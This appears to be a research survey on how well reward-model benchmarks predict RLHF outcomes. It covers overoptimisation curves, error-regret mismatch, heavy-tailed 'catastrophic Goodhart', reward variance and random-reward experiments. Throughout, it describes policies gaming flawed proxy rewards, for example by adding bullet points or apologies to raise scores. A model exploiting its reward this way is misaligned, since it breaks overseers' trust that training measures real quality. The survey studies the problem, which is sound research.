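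Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own ancestor slightly higher than other reward models do. This is consistent with the scores retaining part of the ancestor's log-probabilities. If they do, a reward model with a different ancestor would pull the policy towards the answers that ancestor tends to give. It isn't clear why this would limit test scores, though, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a capable model.

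### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be badly wrong about answers that the benchmark rarely or never includes. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). Error here is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data. Regret, as in EPIC's bound, is the true reward lost by optimising the learned one.

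A sufficiently small error provably guarantees low regret. In a simple version of the argument, every possible answer to a prompt has a probability of at least d in the test data, and the average absolute error is E. The errors on any two answers can then add up to at most E/d. The policy that always gives the answer with the highest learned reward therefore gets at most E/d less true reward than the best policy, which is a small loss when E is much smaller than d.

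With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so d must be smaller than 10⁻⁵¹⁰. No real reward model has an error small enough for this guarantee to be useful.

They also show that for any fixed level of error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. The Mirage reward of Gleave and colleagues illustrates how this can happen, because it was wrong only near one rarely visited state. The rarer such a state is in the data, the smaller the average error, but the optimised policy still goes to it.

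A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the base model gives a certain terrible answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it one point above all the others, which are tied. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the terrible answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of the output. A benchmark built from pairs of the base model's answers would almost certainly leave it out, because only about two pairs in a million would contain it.

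These are worst cases, and a short PPO run would probably never sample this answer. The theorem explains why no level of accuracy that developers can reach in practice can rule out failure, but it gives no estimate of how often real reward models fail in this way.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

If the danger is that a reward model's preferences stop making sense as the policy changes, it may help to test why the reward model prefers one answer to another. This is possible with generative reward models, which are language models that write out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and returns 1 if it prefers the policy's answer and −1 otherwise.

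Lai and colleagues call a reward model's verdict spuriously correct if the model picks the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and also contains a bulleted list, and the reward model scores it higher because of the list. An accuracy benchmark would count this verdict as correct, but a policy trained against the reward model could raise its reward by adding bullet points, even if it left out the sympathy.

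Lai and colleagues found two generative reward models with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7%. However, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 59% for RRM-32B. When they trained Qwen3-8B against each reward model, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

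They therefore proposed a fidelity score, the share of all items for which the reward model gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average results, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.366. The figures were 0.924 and 0.382 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 0.963 and 0.220 on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations.

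The evidence that fidelity predicts better than accuracy is weaker than it looks. Lai and colleagues list full results for six policies, and among these the correlations on HelpSteer3 are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. The much wider gap they published therefore seems to depend mostly on the collapse with RRM-32B. Two of the six reward models had also been trained to give reasons that matched references from Gemini 3 Pro, which is close to what the fidelity score measures. The collapse is still important because it could be predicted from the reward model's reasons but not from its accuracy, though a single case can't show how reliable such predictions are.

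Ma and colleagues made their benchmark resemble the final use more closely. Each pair contains two good answers to the same question, only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. They tested the policies on the benchmark's own questions and judged the answers by the same criteria. Even so, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was only 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, about a quarter of random orderings would match at least that well. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six reward models are too few to support that claim. The benchmark did do better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, which reached correlations of 0.03 and 0.14.

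### When a benchmark score is useful

Benchmark scores work best for choosing a reward model for best-of-n. The evidence for this use covers 113 reward models, and the result makes sense because benchmark accuracy and best-of-n both depend only on the order of the reward model's scores. Benchmark scores on individual domains also help. In Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 tests, scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted results on mathematics and coding especially well.

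For PPO, benchmark scores can reveal a badly broken reward model. The three reward models with reversed labels had the lowest scores of the 17, and two of them produced the worst and second-worst policies. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than simply using the top-ranked model itself. The right choice of reward model therefore depends on the base model.

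Predicting whether training will weaken a particular ability is harder, because most of these studies measured how much someone likes an answer, using human votes, gold reward or users' criteria. Malik and colleagues and Lai and colleagues did test abilities, but they compared reward-model benchmark scores with averages across tests, and an average can rise while one ability falls. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against one reward model, its average rose from 53.9 to 57.6, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, doubled from 26.5 to 53.1. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

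That reward model began as Qwen3-8B, which Lai and colleagues trained to give more accurate verdicts. The training raised its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained against the original Qwen3-8B kept a score of 64.8 on AIME 2025, so the more accurate reward model reduced capability more. Across the six policies with full results, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlates with the final AIME score at 0.05, and accuracy on HelpSteer3 at 0.64. Six policies are too few to establish which figure is closer to the truth.

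One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations comes closer to measuring what a capability forecast needs. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from one language model at a time and checked each answer automatically. They then measured how often a reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one from the same language model. If a fraction p of a language model's answers to a prompt are correct, the within-prompt covariance between correctness and reward is

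$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,r)=p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{wrong}]\big)$$

Accuracy on these pairs measures how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, but not by how much. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct answer in 73% of mathematics pairs but only 44% of programming pairs. It preferred the wrong program more often than the right one, which would be a reason to worry about training a programming model against it. The policy that Frick and colleagues trained on its choices came third of nine in the human votes, but we can't tell from those votes whether the policy's programming got worse.

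The answers in this test come from four particular language models, and a different base model may make different mistakes. Wen and colleagues tried using the base model's own answers instead, with their gold rewards, and it didn't clearly help. Compared with RewardBench's original answers, the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome of PPO rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, while the correlation for best-of-n fell from 0.75 to 0.64. However, they measured only accuracy, which ignores the sizes of the score gaps that the covariance uses.

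## Can overoptimisation be predicted from the reward model?

A benchmark measures a reward model once, before optimisation starts, and Wen and colleagues found that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimisation. Other researchers tracked gold reward throughout optimisation and found that it rises, peaks and falls along a smooth curve. This is the best evidence that a reward model has its own point beyond which further optimisation lowers gold reward, and that point might be the same for different language models.

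### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each pair of a language model's answers, the answer that the gold model scored higher was labelled as the preferred one. They used up to 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and took the gold model's scores as the gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reuses this design and explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

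Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10. The gain in gold reward over the base model, R, followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

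$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b have different values in the two formulas. In both, a larger a means a greater gain and a larger b means an earlier fall. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

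"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the results well when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000. This was a real forecast, although it extrapolated from the first part of the same curve. The paper did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

### Where gold reward peaks

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so

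$$d_{\text{peak}}=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so

$$d_{\text{peak}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right),\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right)$$

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. With more samples, the gain shrinks, reaching zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

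The peak is harder to locate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because its KL divergence depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, but underestimating b by 10% would move the prediction to 35 nats. The same error with best-of-n would make the predicted KL divergence only 23% too high.

Two curves can also cross, so the better of two reward models may depend on how far training goes. With best-of-n, a reward model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 gives less gold reward than the one in the example until d = 2, and more after that.

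### How the reward model's size and data change the curve

Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the amount of data fixed and varied the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, both coefficients, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every size, so only *b* changed. Larger reward models had a smaller *b* with either method. Someone who has fitted the curve for a few sizes can therefore predict the peak gold reward for another size in the same family from its parameter count.

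More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b didn't follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help.

One experiment found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this were true in general, overoptimisation could be predicted from this loss alone. But the experiment's held-out comparisons were between answers from the language model's own family, labelled by the gold reward itself, and someone inspecting a reward model with a public benchmark has neither those answers nor those labels.

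Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law for the amount of data. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the policy's maximum allowed KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. K limits the gain because a policy close to the base model can't favour good answers very strongly. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't gain more than this with N = 2pM. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in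 proportion to the logarithm of M. If K grows faster, the policy risks overoptimising.

They tested the law on much newer models than Gao and colleagues had. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The peak gain in gold reward rose almost linearly with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range of M. The fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, and still about 0.95 or 0.96 when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

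A publisher could report the number of comparisons with the reward model. But Aouad and colleagues fitted the line's slope and starting point separately for each proxy, after optimisation, and they used only one base model. σ also depends on the policy, since it describes the spread of gold rewards among the answers available to the policy.

### What happened with a larger policy

Gao and colleagues tested whether the curve depends on the language model by optimising policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. They made this comparison with a 12-million-parameter proxy and again with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although they had thought the larger one might overoptimise much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward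 was also nearly the same.

In both formulas, the location of the peak depends only on the ratio a/b, while its height also depends on the size of the coefficients. If the larger policy peaks at the same place but gains less, its a and b must both be smaller by about the same factor. For example, reducing a from 1 to 0.8 and b from 0.2 to 0.16 leaves the best-of-n peak at 6.25 nats but lowers the gain from 1.25 to 1. Because the ratio was about the same for both policies, someone who knew the small policy's curve could have predicted when to stop optimising the large one, but not how much it would gain.

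This regularity is real, but the evidence for it is narrow. Both policies tested were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same human demonstrations, so their answers probably had similar strengths and weaknesses. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of those demonstrations.

The KL divergence at the peak also depends on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning reached the same stage at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two. Even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence doesn't translate directly into training time, because the larger policy had diverged less from its starting point after the same number of steps.

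Gao and colleagues estimated a and b by optimising a policy, scoring the results with the gold model, and fitting the curve to those scores, not by inspecting the reward model alone. For a reward model from a new family, a forecaster would have to do at least the early part of this work, which requires a gold reward.

### Why the early slope depends on the base model

We can calculate the start of the curve from the formula for the optimum. Let g be gold reward, r proxy reward and t = 1/β. For a small t, gold reward on one prompt rises by about t·Cov(g, r), and the KL divergence is about t²·Var(r)/2. Eliminating t gives

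$$R\approx\sqrt{2}\;\rho(g,r)\;\mathrm{SD}(g)\;d$$

where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward and SD(g) is the standard deviation of gold reward, both among the base model's answers. The early slope therefore belongs to the reward model and the base model together. If we take correctness as the gold reward in the earlier example with polished answers, the slope is negative for model 1 and positive for model 2.

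The 6-billion-parameter policy may have gained less because its answers were more uniform in quality. Under the formula, that would make SD(g) smaller and the curve flatter. Gao and colleagues don't report SD(g) for either policy, so this is a guess.

### Comparing reward models by their curves

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, applied the best-of-n formula to 14 publicly available reward models. They used mathematics problems, so they could take correctness as the gold reward. Two language models, a Mistral model specialised in mathematics and the general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct, each wrote 1,024 answers to 500 problems. Kim and colleagues fitted one curve, f, to gold reward and another, g, to proxy reward, and defined the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area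 under the gold one:

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence and k is the end of the measured range.

The name is slightly misleading, because γ measures how far the proxy overstates the gain in gold reward, and it can be large before gold reward has fallen at all. If gold reward follows the example curve with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and proxy reward rises in a straight line with slope 1, γ is 0.48 at n = 1,024, but gold reward doesn't peak until about n = 1,400.

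It was nonetheless closely related to how well the optimised models did. Kim and colleagues trained the Mistral model with PPO against ten of the reward models and the Llama model against nine, and γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the results (an r² above 0.7). Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scores, so they looked for a cheaper benchmark that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, which differed in where the right and wrong answers came from and how many there were. These are four of them:

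| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ, Mistral | r² with γ, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

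The top row shows the design of the mathematics part of RewardBench. The correct solutions were written by people, averaged 219 tokens and left out steps, while the incorrect ones were written by machines and averaged 407 tokens, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The best designs used correct and incorrect answers that looked alike and came from many models.

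The bottom row is also some of the best evidence that overoptimisation carries over between language models. Scores on one benchmark, with one fixed set of answers, correlated closely with γ for two policies from different families. If Kim and colleagues used the same 14 reward models for both policies, the two sets of γ values must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with each other, because each correlates so closely with the same scores. A reward model that overestimates one policy's gains on these problems therefore tends to overestimate the other's. Still, the bottom row is the best of 16 designs tested on only 14 reward models, so the true relationship is probably somewhat weaker.

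Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark just to predict γ. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. With at most ten policies, this difference could be chance, or it may arise because they measured γ with best-of-n, which isn't affected by the sizes of score gaps.

The best-of-n curve thus seems to describe newer reward models reasonably well. The curve for reinforcement learning has less recent support. Kim and colleagues didn't fit it, and Aouad and colleagues approximated the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting answers they had already sampled, without training any policies.

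### What an average curve can hide

The smooth curves appear only when we average over many prompts. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy ranked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, an answer about a tornado as the best of 100, and one about a pothole as the best of 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48. Gold reward on this prompt was therefore highest for a wrong answer, so a curve of gold reward doesn't necessarily show what happens to correctness.

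*CriticHack* (2026) reports another hidden failure, in robots trained with a reward model that judges images. The robots' success rate rose during training, but a specific error in their behaviour also increased. Checking only for a fall in overall performance would have missed this error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes a related criticism of comparing average proxy and gold rewards. The average gives little information about the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. The paper proposes comparing the full distributions of rewards instead.

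### Heavy tails

The highest rewards are also where a KL penalty can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask when a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while staying close to the base model. The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, that is, on how quickly higher rewards become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

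$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(\text{reward}>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

Suppose the probability that a base model's answer has a reward above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. If a policy gives answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average reward rises by at least 10 points and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million in 0.001% of cases, its average reward still rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. If the probability of a reward above x is instead e⁻ˣ, which is not heavy-tailed, both policies have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

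A policy that has barely moved from the base model can't have improved much in true quality, unless quality is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues prove that proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality stays no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

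If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, reducing β instead raises true quality without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling-7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 texts made of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B Chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because they included an outlier that could have come from a heavy tail.

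Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so better ones may exist.

A reward model's tail depends on the base model whose answers it scores, as the two results for Starling illustrate. A text that earns an enormous reward contributes to a heavy tail only if the base model would write it often enough. Someone with only the reward model can't calculate how often the base model would write that text, and the result of a test on one language model's answers may not hold for another's.

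The exception is a reward function with a maximum, whose distribution can't be heavy-tailed for any base model. An inspector can often see the maximum directly, as with a rule that returns only 0 or 1. A maximum rules out unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence, but it doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimisation. In the earlier example, the terrible answer that took over the output had an advantage of only one point.

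Light tails don't rule out overoptimisation either. Gao and colleagues clearly observed it, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true quality aren't independent. In their example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, but only to answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder on the proxy never raises average quality by more than one standard deviation.

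In a real reward model, the dependence may come from a scoring pattern that training can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It also compares the policy's internal states on eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences. The policy's activations could therefore serve as a warning sign, but only once the policy has started to produce overoptimised answers.

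## How differently do language models respond to the same reward?

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policies, but both were GPT-3 models. Other researchers have applied one reward to language models from several families, or to one model at different points in pretraining, and the results varied much more.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

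Razin and colleagues trace part of this variation to reward variance. We can see why it matters in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number θ for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to e^θ. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to these numbers raises the average reward fastest. Its component for answer y is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

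where r̄ is the policy's average reward. A component is small if the answer's reward is close to the average, or if the policy rarely gives that answer. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a single answer and 0 to all others. If a language model gives that answer 10% of the time, the component is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If another gives it 0.1% of the time, the component is about 0.001, so training starts about ninety times more slowly.

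The squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)² over all answers. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this sum can't exceed the reward variance, so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the rewards.

A real language model builds its answers token by token, but low variance shrinks its gradient too. A small gradient at the start would matter little if it soon grew, so Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives shrink, which prevents rapid growth. The time t needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount then satisfies

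$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of answers and the network. The bound holds for gold reward as well as proxy reward. It is only a minimum, so high variance permits fast learning but doesn't guarantee it, and the policy may learn the wrong thing.

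A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still raise gold reward arbitrarily slowly. One that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

Which of two reward models is better for training can also depend on the language model. In the proof, a and b are two good answers to the same prompt. The first reward model gives +1 to a and −1 to everything else, and the second does the same for b. Some language models give a fairly often and b almost never, and others do the reverse. All of them start with the same average gold reward, so neither group is weaker at the start.

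Suppose a language model gives answer a 10% of the time and answer b one time in a million. The reward variance is 0.36 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second. For the simplified policy, the minimum time scales with the inverse square root of the variance, so it is 300 times as long under the second reward model. If another language model gives b 10% of the time and a one time in a million, the minimum time is longer under the first reward model. Ranking the two reward models correctly for both language models therefore requires knowing which answers each language model tends to give.

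### Does variance predict the gain in gold reward?

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained five reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers varied from 0% to 100% across the five, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They built a sixth reward model by copying the gold scores and shrinking them a thousandfold on half of the prompts. It still ranked the answers to every prompt perfectly, but it gave nearly equal scores to many of them. They then trained Pythia with RLOO against each reward model.

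After one epoch of training, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance on the base model's answers and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy, measured on pairs of those answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.940, where accuracy covered both the base model's answers and those from UltraFeedback. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance did worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, although the gains levelled off sooner and could later reverse.

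These correlations apparently cover only the six reward models, and the negative correlation depends on the sixth. Among the five trained reward models, the published values of on-policy accuracy and variance have a correlation of 0.999. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough when someone deliberately removes the variance, but it can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance among ordinarily trained reward models.

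Variance was also a much weaker predictor when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia model. The table gives each measure's correlation with the increase in gold reward.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
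| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards scaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The combined measure did best in all five experiments, as the covariance formula suggests. When the base model and gold reward are fixed, the covariance depends on how well the proxy agrees with gold, which accuracy roughly measures, and on how widely the proxy's scores vary. Variance alone predicted the increase in proxy reward much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98.

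### Four public reward models on six language models

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six language models against each of four publicly available reward models. They had tuned four of the language models on UltraFeedback, and the other two were Meta's instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, labelled "Instruct" below. The table gives the gain in gold reward with RLOO, averaged over three runs. Each row's gains are in standard deviations of gold reward among that language model's answers before training, so the unit differs between rows.

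| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

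Each of the three smaller language models did best with a different reward model. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the Llama-3.2-1B that Razin and colleagues had tuned and the worst for Meta's Instruct version, although both language models come from the same pretrained model. This reversal depends on the algorithm, because with GRPO all four reward models worked about equally well for Razin and colleagues' version. But GRPO produced another reversal, in which GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the smallest gain for Pythia-1B (0.067) and the largest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.159).

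For all three larger language models, however, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first, though its lead on the Instruct version was within the variation between runs. It also has the highest RewardBench score of the four, 90.9. RM-Gemma-2B, which has the lowest at 65.4, gave the smallest gain for four of the six language models. On all six, it had the lowest on-policy accuracy, the highest variance and the largest increase in proxy reward. The theory allows two reward models to swap places completely when the language model changes, but these four kept many of their differences.

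The choice of language model seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward model. Averaged over the four reward models, gains ranged from 0.095 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 0.288 for Llama-3.2-1B. Averaged over the six language models, they ranged only from 0.152 to 0.181. This comparison is rough because the units differ, but reward variance also differed between language models. Under RM-Tulu-V2-8B, it was 0.600 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.299 for the Instruct version, probably because Meta's earlier training had made the answers more uniform.

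### Rewards from a coin flip

A learned reward model has millions or billions of parameters, so its effect on a particular language model might depend on a preference nobody has noticed. Random rewards remove this possibility, because a program gives each answer a 1 or 0 by coin flip. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so its covariance with correctness is zero for every language model, and training to the exact optimum would leave the base model unchanged.

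Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Random rewards don't favor any answer over another, so the difference between models must come from the models themselves and how the training procedure acts on them. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

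#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attributed the effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.2, a token can go from 80% to 96% before clipping takes effect, but a token at 2% can only reach 2.4%. Common tokens can therefore gain more probability, so random rewards could strengthen whatever the language model already tends to do. This would help a language model if those tendencies are good, but do little for it otherwise.

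Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on the effect of clipping and argue that it provides no useful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't make it more accurate.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In 30 of its runs with random rewards, no token's probability moved far enough to trigger clipping. In five of these runs, the model's score on arithmetic problems still rose by more than 10 points, including one rise from 16% to 85.5%. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for such gains, though it may affect how often they occur or how long they last.

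#### Contaminated benchmarks

If a language model saw the test problems during pretraining, random updates might help it recall the answers without making it better at mathematics. Mao and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included benchmark problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5 but random rewards did not. Yan and colleagues studied the model's internals and argued that its middle layers retrieve memorised answers.

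This probably explains some of the gain on MATH-500, but not every gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report improvements in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems and saw large gains in some runs of the open model OLMo-2-7B. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for those gains, although a huge training corpus could contain similar problems.

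#### The strength of the language model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a stronger language model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each answer is rewarded. A model that is right 75% of the time gives two wrong answers in a group of eight, on average, and one of them is rewarded. A model that is right only 25% of the time gives six, of which three are rewarded. This may explain why a stronger model loses less accuracy. It is less clear why accuracy should rise, since a correct answer is as likely to go unrewarded as to be rewarded.

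According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse, and they attributed the gains reported from random rewards to details of the algorithms and flaws in evaluation.

### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each language model trains on its own answers, so two models given the same reward function still receive different training data. Mao and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of main pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic questions. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, with identical coin-flip rewards and no clipping.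 They repeated this 16 times and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

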